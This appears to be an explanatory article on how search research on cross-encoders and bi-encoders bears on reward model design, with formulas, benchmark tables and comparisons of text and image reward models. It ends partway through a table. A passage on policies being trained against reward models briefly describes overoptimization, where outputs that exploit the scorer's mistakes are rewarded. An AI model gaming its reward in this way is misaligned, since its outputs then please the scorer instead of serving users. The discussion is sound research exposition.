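# Cross-encoders, bi-encoders and reward models: what search research teaches about scoring model outputs

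## How search engines and reward models score text

Search engines rank documents by scoring how well each one answers a query. Reward models similarly score how well a language model's output answers a prompt, and developers use that score to train the model or to pick among its outputs. Both tasks require a neural network to compare two texts, and there are two main designs for doing this. A bi-encoder turns each text into a vector separately and then compares the vectors. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, so the words of one can change how the network represents the words of the other. Search researchers have spent years measuring the strengths and weaknesses of each design. Search engines commonly run the two in sequence, while nearly all reward models are cross-encoders.

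### Retrieve, then rerank

*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives "average salary for dental hygienist in nebraska" as an example of a query that simple word matching handles badly. A good passage might list hourly pay for hygienists in Omaha without using the words "average", "salary" or "Nebraska", while a passage with all the right words might be about dentists. If the answer were in MS MARCO, a collection of 8,841,823 web passages that search researchers often use for their tests, the engine would have to find it among them while the user waits.

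The usual solution has two stages. First, a retriever, which uses little compute per document, searches the whole collection and returns perhaps 100 candidates. Then a reranker, which uses more compute per document, scores those candidates against the query and reorders them, and the user sees the top ten. (The numbers come from a code example by Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*; some engines add further reranking stages.) This arrangement is old but still standard. Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*, call reranking a critical stage of current systems, including those that fetch documents for a language model.

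Engineers tune the retrieval and reranking stages for different goals. In the pipeline of *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), the first stage runs two retrievers side by side, one that matches keywords with the BM25 formula and one that compares vectors, and then merges their lists. This stage aims for recall at large depth, which means getting as many of the relevant articles as possible into the candidate pool, in any order. A cross-encoder then reorders the pool to put the first relevant article as near the top as possible. It cannot recover an article that both retrievers missed, because it only reorders the articles it receives.

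### The two scoring formulas

When the retriever is a bi-encoder, its score is

s(q, d) = f(q) · g(d)

Here q is the query and d is the document. The networks f and g each turn a text into a list of numbers, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if f(q) = (2, 1) and g(d) = (3, −1), the dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. In practice, the lists have hundreds of entries or more.

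In this formula, g(d) does not depend on the query, so an engine can compute it for every passage in advance and store the results in a vector database, as *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes. When a query arrives, the engine computes only f(q) and then looks for the stored vectors with the largest dot products. The drawback is that the engine computes each passage's vector without knowing the query, so one vector for a page about dental careers in Nebraska has to serve questions about pay, licensing and training courses.

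The reranker is usually a cross-encoder:

s(q, d) = w · Enc(q, d)

In the usual cross-encoder, which Zhao and colleagues describe, the query and the passage enter a transformer (the standard neural network for text) as one sequence, with one marker at the front and another between them. In every layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on every other token, so the representation of "salary" in the query can take in a figure in dollars per hour from the passage. After the last layer, the vector at the front marker represents the whole pair, and a learned list of weights, w, turns it into one number.

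A cross-encoder can't process passages ahead of time, because its representation of each passage depends on the query. With 100 candidates, it has to run on 100 pairs, while a bi-encoder needs only what *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) calls "a single vector lookup". Scoring all of MS MARCO with a cross-encoder would take 8.8 million runs for one query, which is why search engines use it in the second stage. Late interaction is a compromise that encodes the texts separately but keeps one vector per token and compares the tokens at the end.

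### The standard reward model

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. In the default design, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers add a small linear layer that produces a single number. They feed in the prompt x and the output y as one sequence, take the hidden state (the network's internal vector) at the last token, and let the new layer turn it into a score:

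r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

This is the cross-encoder formula with different symbols. Roitman calls the design "structurally identical" to classification with BERT, the 2018 text encoder on which many search cross-encoders build. Unlike BERT, most language models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the prompt comes first, the output's tokens can draw on the prompt's tokens, but not the reverse. Only the last token can draw on the whole text, so the model computes the score from that token.

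To train the model, developers need comparisons. For one prompt, a person or an automated judge looks at two outputs and marks one as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, then supposes that every output has a hidden strength, and that its chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the chance that the chosen output wins works out as

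P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the chosen output scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the model's probability for the human verdict is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The strength of the correction is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.18 for the pair in the right order and 0.82 for the pair in the wrong one. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another output for the same prompt.

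Although training uses pairs, the finished model scores one output at a time. This pointwise pattern is the most widely used, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models. Other reward models compare two outputs directly, and generative judges write a critique before giving a score or instead of giving one.

### Two uses of the score

Best-of-n is the simpler use. The language model samples n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, so all the extra computation happens at inference, where each answer requires generating and scoring n outputs. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring outputs, the procedure becomes rejection sampling.

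GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, uses the score to change the model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G outputs, and the reward model gives them scores r_1 to r_G. Each output then gets an advantage, which measures how far it stands above or below its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

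Four outputs with scores 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.94, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes every token of the fourth output more likely and every token of the first two less likely. Two brakes limit the change. A clipping rule takes away the incentive to move token probabilities far from those that produced the sample, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy. Then the changed policy samples new outputs for new prompts and the cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches or more. (GRPO also works without a reward model, for instance when a program can check whether a math answer is right.)

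Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the result of either procedure. This suits a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry, because that training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores. GRPO also removes their scale. Scores of 1.005, 1.010, 1.015 and 1.030 would produce the same four advantages as above, so in a group of nearly equal outputs, small and possibly arbitrary score differences lead to updates as large as those from big differences.

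### Policies as retrievers, reward models as rerankers

Best-of-n works much like search, with one component proposing candidates and another ranking them. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) map one onto the other in full. The prompt is the query, an output is a document, and the set of all possible outputs is the collection. The policy is the retriever and the reward model is the reranker. Checking whether N sampled answers include a correct one corresponds to checking whether the top N passages include a relevant one. Jin and colleagues also treat preference training as distillation from a compute-intensive reranker into a lightweight retriever.

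A reward model computes the same kind of function as a search cross-encoder, so that comparison is close to literal. The comparison between a language model and a bi-encoder is looser. Jin and colleagues argue that the two are similar because a language model chooses each next token by a dot product between its current hidden state and a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that this token-by-token matching differs from retrieval. The dot product selects one token, not a whole output. The network also computes a new hidden state after each token from the prompt and everything generated so far, whereas a bi-encoder encodes its two texts separately.

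A policy also has no stored list of outputs to choose from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible outputs of exactly 100 tokens, far too many to store or index. A retriever returns the 100 documents it scores highest, whereas a policy normally samples at random, so it can produce the same output twice or miss a very probable one. Search findings about rerankers therefore plausibly apply to reward models, but applying findings about retrievers to policies takes more care.

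Even for rerankers, two differences could keep findings from search research from applying to reward models. The first is when the text is written. A search collection, such as the passages about dental pay, exists before the query, and the stored vector for each passage can be reused for the next one. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the policy writes its outputs after the prompt arrives, so they can't be encoded in advance. The reward model typically scores each output once, and the next step brings new outputs from a slightly different policy. These may also stop resembling the outputs in the reward model's training data. In Lambert's example, a length limit keeps cutting answers off, so the reward model has to score a kind of text it was not trained for, and its scores become unpredictable.

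The other difference is that a policy is trained to raise its score, while most documents are not written to fool the scorer. Some web authors do write for the ranking, but whoever posted the hygienists' pay table was probably writing for hygienists. A policy's outputs are scored at every training step, and the training algorithm changes its weights to raise that score. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, answers will tend to get longer. Because the reward is only a proxy for quality, past some point a higher reward can go with worse outputs, which researchers call overoptimization. A reranker that makes a rare, odd mistake on web pages may never be given the page that triggers it, but a policy in training keeps producing new text, and any output that triggers such a mistake in the reward model is rewarded for it.

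### How researchers measure a scorer

Search papers most often report nDCG@10, the normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Human judges first give passages a relevance grade g, with 0 for irrelevant. For a ranking, one then computes

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of (2^(g_i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

and divides by the DCG@10 of the best possible ranking. The logarithm makes lower positions count for less. If a query has a single relevant passage, with grade 1, nDCG@10 is 1.0 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it falls below tenth place. If there are two relevant passages, of grades 3 and 1, putting them on top in the wrong order gives 0.71. Researchers average the figure over all queries and often multiply it by 100.

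Zhao and colleagues point out that most MS MARCO queries have only one passage labeled relevant, though the collection probably contains more relevant ones. A scorer is therefore penalized for ranking an equally good but unlabeled passage first.

The basic measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen output scores higher than the rejected one. RewardBench, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes as the first benchmark for reward models, uses this measure. Random guessing gets 50%. *IdeaReward* (2026) counts a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every output the same score also gets 50%.

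A stricter version of the test counts an item as correct only if the reward model scores the right output above every alternative. *RMGAP* (2026) calls this best-of-N accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct output and three wrong ones for most of its test, so guessing gets 25%. Best-of-N accuracy is easy to confuse with pairwise accuracy, but a model that wins 90% of its pairs would win all three comparisons only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent, which they seldom are. *RewardBench 2* also includes prompts with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, it checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This matters for GRPO, where a preference for "red" over "green" would otherwise become a training signal.

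Pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally, whereas nDCG discounts results lower in the ranking. A reward model can therefore do well on pairwise accuracy by telling good outputs from bad ones and still be poor at telling good from excellent, which is the distinction best-of-n relies on when n is large. Both measures also use texts collected before the test began, so neither accounts for a policy that changes in response to the score.

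## Why reading both texts together is more accurate in search, and by how much

A bi-encoder can't produce every ranking, because it has to score documents with a dot product. Suppose each text is represented by a single number instead of hundreds, and three documents have the numbers −1, 0.5 and 2. A query with a positive number ranks them 2, 0.5, −1, a query with a negative number reverses that order, and a query at zero ties all three. No query puts the document at 0.5 first. Better training can't help, because whichever document has the middle number can't rank first, even if it is the only right answer to a common question.

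A second dimension solves this. The three documents can sit 120 degrees apart on a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A query that points the same way as one of them scores 1 with that document and −0.5 with the other two, so each document can rank first. This works for any number of documents on the circle, but the gaps between scores shrink as more are added. With 16 evenly spaced documents, the top document scores 1 and its two neighbors score 0.92.

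Returning pairs of documents is harder. If a bi-encoder places four documents at the four points of a compass, a query pointing northeast ranks the north and east documents highest. But no query can rank the north and south documents highest, because their scores are always negatives of each other. A cross-encoder doesn't give documents fixed positions, so it can score both north and south high for one query and low for the next.

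### How many dimensions a collection needs

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a general lower bound. Take a collection of n documents, with all vectors of length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query ranks exactly those k on top, and that the lowest of them scores at least 2γ above the best of the rest. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

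d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof works by showing that the query vectors need room. Take two different sets, S and T, and the queries u_S and u_T that retrieve them. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. Query u_S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and u_T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives

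(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the big ball holds at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There are C(n, k) small balls, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

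Weller and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a bi-encoder needs when γ = 0.1, a value they consider typical of current models. With a million documents, it needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, 52 for any set of ten, 425 for any set of 100 and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

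These are minimums, and an experiment in the same paper suggests that more dimensions are needed in practice. Weller and colleagues removed the language model and optimized the numbers in the vectors directly on the test answers. They used k = 2 and added documents until the optimizer could no longer get every pair right. For 100 documents, it needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. A cubic curve fitted to the breaking points predicts failure at about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, though these predictions extrapolate far beyond the small experiments.

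Later mathematical work makes the limit look less severe. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate every set of k documents from the rest of a collection of any size, if any positive margin will do. Five dimensions are therefore enough for pairs. That margin may be too small to use in practice, since for 46 documents the known construction guarantees only about 10^−8, which rounding would erase. But Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the largest possible margin, on the order of 1/√k, requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) for a collection of n documents. When k is small, going from a million documents to a billion therefore less than doubles the number of dimensions needed. They also found that separating the same sets takes many more dimensions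 with the training loss Weller and colleagues used than with the sigmoid loss, so some of the failures in the free-vector experiment may come from the loss and not from the geometry.

### A simple dataset that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a dataset that tests the same idea in plain English. Each document lists things that one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as quokkas. There are 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, and each query has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a pool of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that pool.

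The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to reach 20% recall@100, meaning they placed less than about a fifth of the right documents in their top 100. BM25, which matches keywords, scored close to 100%. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model still found less than 60% of the answers in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly. That comparison favors reading the texts together, but Gemini is also a far more capable model than the embedders and had a chance to reason, so we can't tell from it how much the architecture contributed.

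The dimension bound doesn't explain these failures either. Freely adjustable vectors solved the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, while the embedding models had 1,024 or more. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, blame the unusual documents, each a list of 48 unrelated likes, and a similarity measure that the models learned for other purposes. When they fine-tuned an embedding model on LIMIT-style data, its recall@10 rose from about 1% to about 40%.

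Weller and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning, but reached at most 2.8%. They trained on likes that never appear in the test, whereas S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random. The fine-tuned model that improved on LIMIT also got worse on MS MARCO, where its recall@100 fell by more than 40%.

The limited capacity of a single vector can still be an obstacle for some kinds of relevance. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct queries and documents for which single vectors would need exponentially many dimensions, while a modest number of vectors per text is enough. Fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models on ANDOR, a benchmark they based on this construction.

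### The query encoder as the weak link

For most existing benchmarks, the stored document vectors are good enough. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* by freezing a bi-encoder's document vectors g(d) and, for each test query, using the known answers to search directly for the query vector that would retrieve them best. They then compared that vector with the one a trained query encoder f produced.

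Across 20 datasets, the best query vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents in nearly every case. This held even for documents encoded by DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The trained query encoders usually failed to produce such vectors, rarely retrieving more than 50% of the relevant documents and often less than 25%.

Fine-tuning helped the embedding model memorize more than it helped it generalize. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching queries to documents takes reasoning, a fine-tuned embedding model with 4 billion parameters retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues note that they used a single fine-tuning recipe, so a better one might narrow this gap.

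They also prove that learning f can be very hard even when a small network could compute it. In their artificial task, each document has a binary code. Each bit of the code that a query should retrieve depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. Changing one word can flip several bits and send the search to a completely different part of the collection. A learner that works only from averages over the training data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs exponentially many steps to beat random guessing. Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived, and ordinary linear algebra solves it from individual examples. Still, it shows that training may not find a good vector even when one exists.

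### What separate encoding would ask of a reward model

None of these papers studied reward models, so applying their results to rewards is an inference. The dimension bound, at least, seems to matter little for reward models. When picking the best of 16 outputs, n is 16 and k is 1. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.16, so the minimum is two dimensions. Four dimensions are enough to separate the best output from the rest by at least 0.5. If the outputs are placed at the 16 points (±½, ±½, ±½, ±½), a prompt vector at one of these points scores 1 with the output there and at most 0.5 with any other.

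GRPO uses the scores of the whole group, not only the best one, but producing them all isn't much harder than picking the winner. If 16 outputs have linearly independent vectors in 16 or more dimensions, then for any list of 16 scores, some prompt vector produces it. Language models have hidden states with thousands of dimensions. A reward model also only compares outputs written for the same prompt, so it never has to retrieve arbitrary sets from a collection of millions.

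The harder problem is that the output encoder g works without the prompt, so its vector has to record every property that any prompt might require. The same paragraph could be an output for a user who wants under 100 words, one who wants no letter "e", or one who wants a summary that agrees with an attached contract. Its vector would need to contain its length, its letters and each factual claim, in a form that a dot product can pick out. The problem is milder in search, because many queries mainly concern a page's topic.

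The prompt encoder f has the opposite difficulty, because its vector has to encode the answer before any output arrives. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and the outputs "408" and "407". To score "408" higher, f has to work out the product. A cross-encoder can check the proposed number instead, and can reject 407 because the product must end in 8, as 7 × 4 does. For a long proof, a cross-encoder can compare each step with the problem, while f would have to anticipate what would make any proof acceptable.

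Adding dimensions doesn't remove this burden. With as many dimensions as documents, a bi-encoder can reproduce any table of scores if each document has its own axis and f(q) lists the scores of all the documents for q. But then f has to compute every score, and the dot product only selects one of them.

The standard reward model shares part of this limitation, because it also has to process the prompt before the output. But it processes the output with the prompt as context, whereas a bi-encoder lets the two interact only through one dot product.

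### Measured gaps between the two designs

*Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) traces today's cross-encoders to 2019, when Nogueira and Cho used BERT to rerank passages. In Gruber's tests, MiniLM-L6, a cross-encoder with only 22.7 million parameters trained on MS MARCO, reranked BM25's results for web queries from the same source and raised nDCG@10 from 0.493 to 0.701. The gain was smaller on eight datasets from other fields, where it scored 0.471 against BM25's 0.438, and on BRIGHT it made the ranking worse.

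That comparison is with keyword search. *In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2022) compares cross-encoders with bi-encoders. It tests models fine-tuned on MS MARCO, both on MS MARCO itself and on BEIR, a collection of 18 other datasets that includes biomedical, financial and news texts. The cross-encoder monoT5 and the bi-encoder GTR both start from the language model T5, while the bi-encoder SGPT builds on GPT. The MS MARCO column below gives MRR@10, which scores each query 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second and so on down to tenth, then averages the scores. The BEIR column gives the average nDCG@10.

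| Model | Design | Parameters | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword matching | – | 0.187 | 0.432 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 60M | 0.356 | 0.425 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 220M | 0.381 | 0.478 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 3B | 0.398 | 0.532 |
| GTR | bi-encoder | 1.24B | 0.385 | 0.453 |
| GTR | bi-encoder | 4.8B | 0.388 | 0.458 |
| SGPT | bi-encoder | 5.8B | 0.335 | 0.490 |

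On MS MARCO, the largest cross-encoder beats the largest GTR model by only 0.010. On BEIR, it leads by 0.074 and wins on 16 of the 18 datasets. The exceptions are ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, and Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. In both, the query and the target are the same kind of text, whereas MS MARCO pairs questions with passages.

The BEIR result is probably the more relevant one for reward models, because a policy's outputs drift away from the reward model's training data. But BEIR's documents are unfamiliar only because they come from other fields, while a policy's outputs are optimized against the reward model that scores them.

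### Architecture, size and training data

Model size alone doesn't explain the gap on BEIR. The 220-million-parameter cross-encoder scores 0.478 on BEIR, compared with 0.458 for the 4.8-billion-parameter GTR model, although it is slightly behind on MS MARCO. Starting from BM25's candidates doesn't explain the gap either. On eight of the datasets, Rosa and colleagues used the same cross-encoder to rerank 1,000 documents from BM25 and 1,000 from a GTR model, and the average score was 0.496 in both cases.

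GTR may be weaker partly because its vectors have 768 dimensions at every model size, a design choice that isn't essential to bi-encoders. Rosa and colleagues suspect that this is why quadrupling its parameters raised its BEIR score by only 0.005. SGPT's vectors grow with the model, to 4,096 dimensions for the largest, and its scores kept improving with size. The study also left out bi-encoders that had learned from a cross-encoder or been specially pretrained for search, so it measures the gap under fairly plain training.

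A more recent pair of models allows a closer comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built an embedding model and a reranker in each of three sizes from the same Qwen3 language models. The embedding model uses the last hidden state of each text as its vector. The reranker's score depends on how likely it is to output "yes" rather than "no" when prompted to judge whether the document matches the query. The table shows retrieval scores out of 100. In every test, the rerankers reordered the top 100 results of the smallest embedding model.

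| Test | Embedding 0.6B | Reranker 0.6B | Embedding 8B | Reranker 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.82 | 65.80 | 69.44 | 69.02 |
| Chinese | 71.02 | 71.31 | 78.21 | 77.45 |
| Multilingual | 64.64 | 66.36 | 70.88 | 72.94 |
| Code | 75.41 | 73.42 | 80.68 | 81.22 |
| Long documents | 50.26 | 67.28 | – | 70.19 |

At 0.6 billion parameters, reading the texts together gains 4.0 points in English and very little in Chinese, and it loses 2.0 points on average on code. Within code, it gains 8 points at finding code edits but loses 14 at matching questions with database queries. The largest gain, 17 points, is on long documents. This fits the idea that a single vector has trouble recording everything a reader might ask about, because a long document has more to record.

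At 8 billion parameters, the two designs are about level on the four tests with scores for both. But the comparison is unfair to the 8B reranker, because it could only reorder what the 0.6B embedding model had found, while the 8B embedding model searched the whole collection. The rerankers also did not get the training stage in which the embedding models learned from about 150 million synthetic text pairs. Without that stage, the 0.6B embedding model's average over a broad set of English tasks falls from 70.70 to 65.59. The training data therefore matters about as much as the change of architecture, at least for this model.

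In the English test, moving from the 0.6B to the 8B embedding model gains 7.6 points, nearly twice what adding the 0.6B reranker gains. Reranking also improves results for the successor models, which handle images as well as text, as it did for the small text models. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that rerankers of all sizes beat the 2B embedding model whose top 100 results they reordered, and that the largest reranker did best on most tasks.

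Training can make a large difference to accuracy even when the architecture stays the same. Gruber describes a preprint that compared dedicated rerankers with decision models, general-purpose models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question. Both kinds read the query and passage together, and each pair used the same base model. The dedicated reranker scored 0.05 to 0.29 higher in nDCG@10 at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, and the two tied at 27 billion. The differences at the smaller sizes are often larger than the gap between cross-encoders and bi-encoders, so a comparison that doesn't control for training is weak evidence about architecture.

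For well-trained models of equal size, reading both texts together seems to add between zero and four points on ordinary passages. The gain can be much larger on long documents or when the texts differ from the training data. These figures are rough because no study here varies only the architecture.

### The case for bi-encoders

*In Defense of Dual-Encoders for Neural Ranking* (Menon et al., 2022) argues, as Rosa and colleagues summarize it, that a bi-encoder with large enough embeddings has the capacity to perform about as well as a cross-encoder. If this is right, most of the remaining gap must come from training, and developers could narrow it with better methods, such as distillation from a cross-encoder.

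Much of the newer evidence suggests that bi-encoders have enough capacity. Five dimensions are enough in principle for LIMIT, and Wikum and colleagues found that suitable query vectors exist for nearly every benchmark they tried. The two 8B Qwen3 models score about the same, which also suggests that a large, heavily trained bi-encoder can catch up with a cross-encoder on common tests.

Rosa and colleagues object that Menon and colleagues tested only on data similar to the training data. Rosa and colleagues' own experiments also found a near tie on such data. They cite an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, which found that bi-encoders competed well with rerankers on familiar data but did substantially worse in new domains. Pretraining on text from the new domain helped, which again suggests a training problem.

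But a training problem isn't necessarily easy to fix. In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a single-vector embedding model learned the LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 7% of the answers to new queries, although every relevant document had appeared in training. A late-interaction model, which compares individual tokens, found 99.8%. It could learn a general rule for matching words, while the single-vector model had to learn where to place each new query. A cross-encoder can also compare tokens directly, so it probably benefits in the same way. If so, its advantage comes less from what it can represent than from what it can learn from a limited number of examples.

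### When reranking doesn't help

Adding a cross-encoder doesn't always improve a ranking. On Touché-2020, a BEIR dataset of arguments about controversial questions, BM25 scores 0.442. The 3B cross-encoder in the study by Rosa and colleagues scored 0.299. Four years later, Gruber ran 22 decision-model set-ups and nine dedicated rerankers on the same dataset, and the best of them reached 0.411. The bi-encoders that Rosa and colleagues tested did even worse, at 0.256 or below, so this failure isn't specific to cross-encoders. (Rerankers can also get worse when they receive more candidates, which is a separate problem.)

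Rerankers failed for a clearer reason in Gruber's tests on long German documents, where they saw too little of each document. The documents had a median length of 8,390 tokens, and the answer to a query could be anywhere in them. Qwen3 Embedding 8B, which read up to 30,000 tokens of each document, supplied the top 20 candidates and scored 0.550 by itself. When the rerankers received only the first 1,024 tokens of each candidate, all 31 systems made this ranking worse. Qwen3 Reranker 8B, built on a language model of the same family and size as the embedding model, scored 0.470.

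With the first 8,192 tokens, the same reranker scored 0.662, and 23 of the 31 systems significantly improved on the embedding model. The right document was among the 20 candidates for only 70.5% of queries, so 0.662 is close to the highest score any reranker could have reached. The architecture was the same in both tests, and the difference came from how much of the document the reranker could read. A reward model that cuts off long outputs could fail in the same way, because a mistake after the cutoff can't affect the score.

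## Reward models that encode prompt and output separately

Researchers use bi-encoder rewards mainly in image generation. The prompt is text and the output is an image, so each naturally gets its own encoder. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, supplied both. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web. In each batch, training moved each image's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the text describes the image. This training did not teach CLIP which images people like, so researchers fine-tuned it on human preferences to turn it into a reward model.

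### PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built PickScore this way. Its score for a prompt x and an image y is

s(x, y) = T · (E_txt(x) · E_img(y))

where E_txt and E_img are CLIP's text and image encoders and T is a scaling factor. CLIP's vectors have length 1, so their dot products all lie between −1 and 1, and T spreads them out. If T is 100, dot products of 0.22 and 0.21 become scores of 22 and 21, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first image a 73% chance of winning.

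The preferences came from a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. PickScore's training data contained 583,747 of these comparisons, made by 4,375 users. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduces HPSv2, which has the same design. It starts from a CLIP model of the same size and learns from 798,000 human choices. Its predecessor, HPS, used a smaller CLIP model. *Human Preference Score* (2023) reports that HPS puts more weight than CLIP on aesthetic quality and less on a direct match with the prompt.

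*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a joint design built on BLIP, another model for images and text. BLIP's image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and its text encoder attends to those vectors as it reads the prompt, which is called cross-attention. The encoding of the word "red" can therefore depend on the red parts of the image. A small network then turns the result into a score. The image encoder runs without the prompt, so the prompt and image interact only in the text encoder. To produce the training data, hired annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

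### The 2023 comparison

Xu and colleagues compared ImageReward with HPS and PickScore on two tasks. In best-of-64, each reward model picked one image out of 64. Each was also used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Their fine-tuning method, ReFL, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and passes the gradient of that image's reward back into the generator. Annotators then ranked the images. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the resulting image to one from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

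| Use | Prompts | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | from real users | 67.2 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Best-of-64 | multi-task benchmark | 69.2 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuning | from real users | 52.9 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning | multi-task benchmark | 52.9 | 55.1 | 58.7 |

ImageReward has the highest win rate in every row, but it leads PickScore by only 1.2 to 3.6 points. Each win rate would have a sampling error of about two points even with 466 prompts, the number of real-user prompts in the paper's main fine-tuning test. In three of the four rows, the two bi-encoders differ from each other by more than PickScore and ImageReward do.

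Besides their architecture, the reward models also differ in their base models and in whose preferences they learned from. Xu and colleagues were testing their own model, and the annotators in their human evaluations followed the same ranking rules as those who produced its training data.

Each model does better on its own test data. On the ImageReward test set, ImageReward agrees with the human choice in 65.1% of pairs and PickScore in 62.8%. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues report 61.1% for ImageReward and 70.5% for PickScore.

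The three models are about equally good at picking a single winner. In a test with eight images per prompt, HPS ranked the annotators' favorite first for 39.9% of prompts, ImageReward for 39.6% and PickScore for 38.3%. ImageReward was better at placing the favorite in its top four, which it did for 90.8% of prompts, compared with about 84% for the other two.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues controlled for the preference data by adding a small scoring network to CLIP and training it on their own rankings in a similar way. With about 8,000 prompts, the CLIP version reached 63.0% accuracy and the BLIP version 65.1%. The BLIP version needed about 1,000 prompts to match CLIP's result. This favors joint reading, but they note that BLIP's pretraining data may explain part of the difference.

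### Rewards built on vision-language models

Newer joint reward models start from vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.5 million comparisons. The paper also introduced HPDv3, a dataset that covers newer image generators and real photographs. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures (in percent) for predicting human choices on four test sets.

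| Reward model | Prompt and image | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | read separately | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
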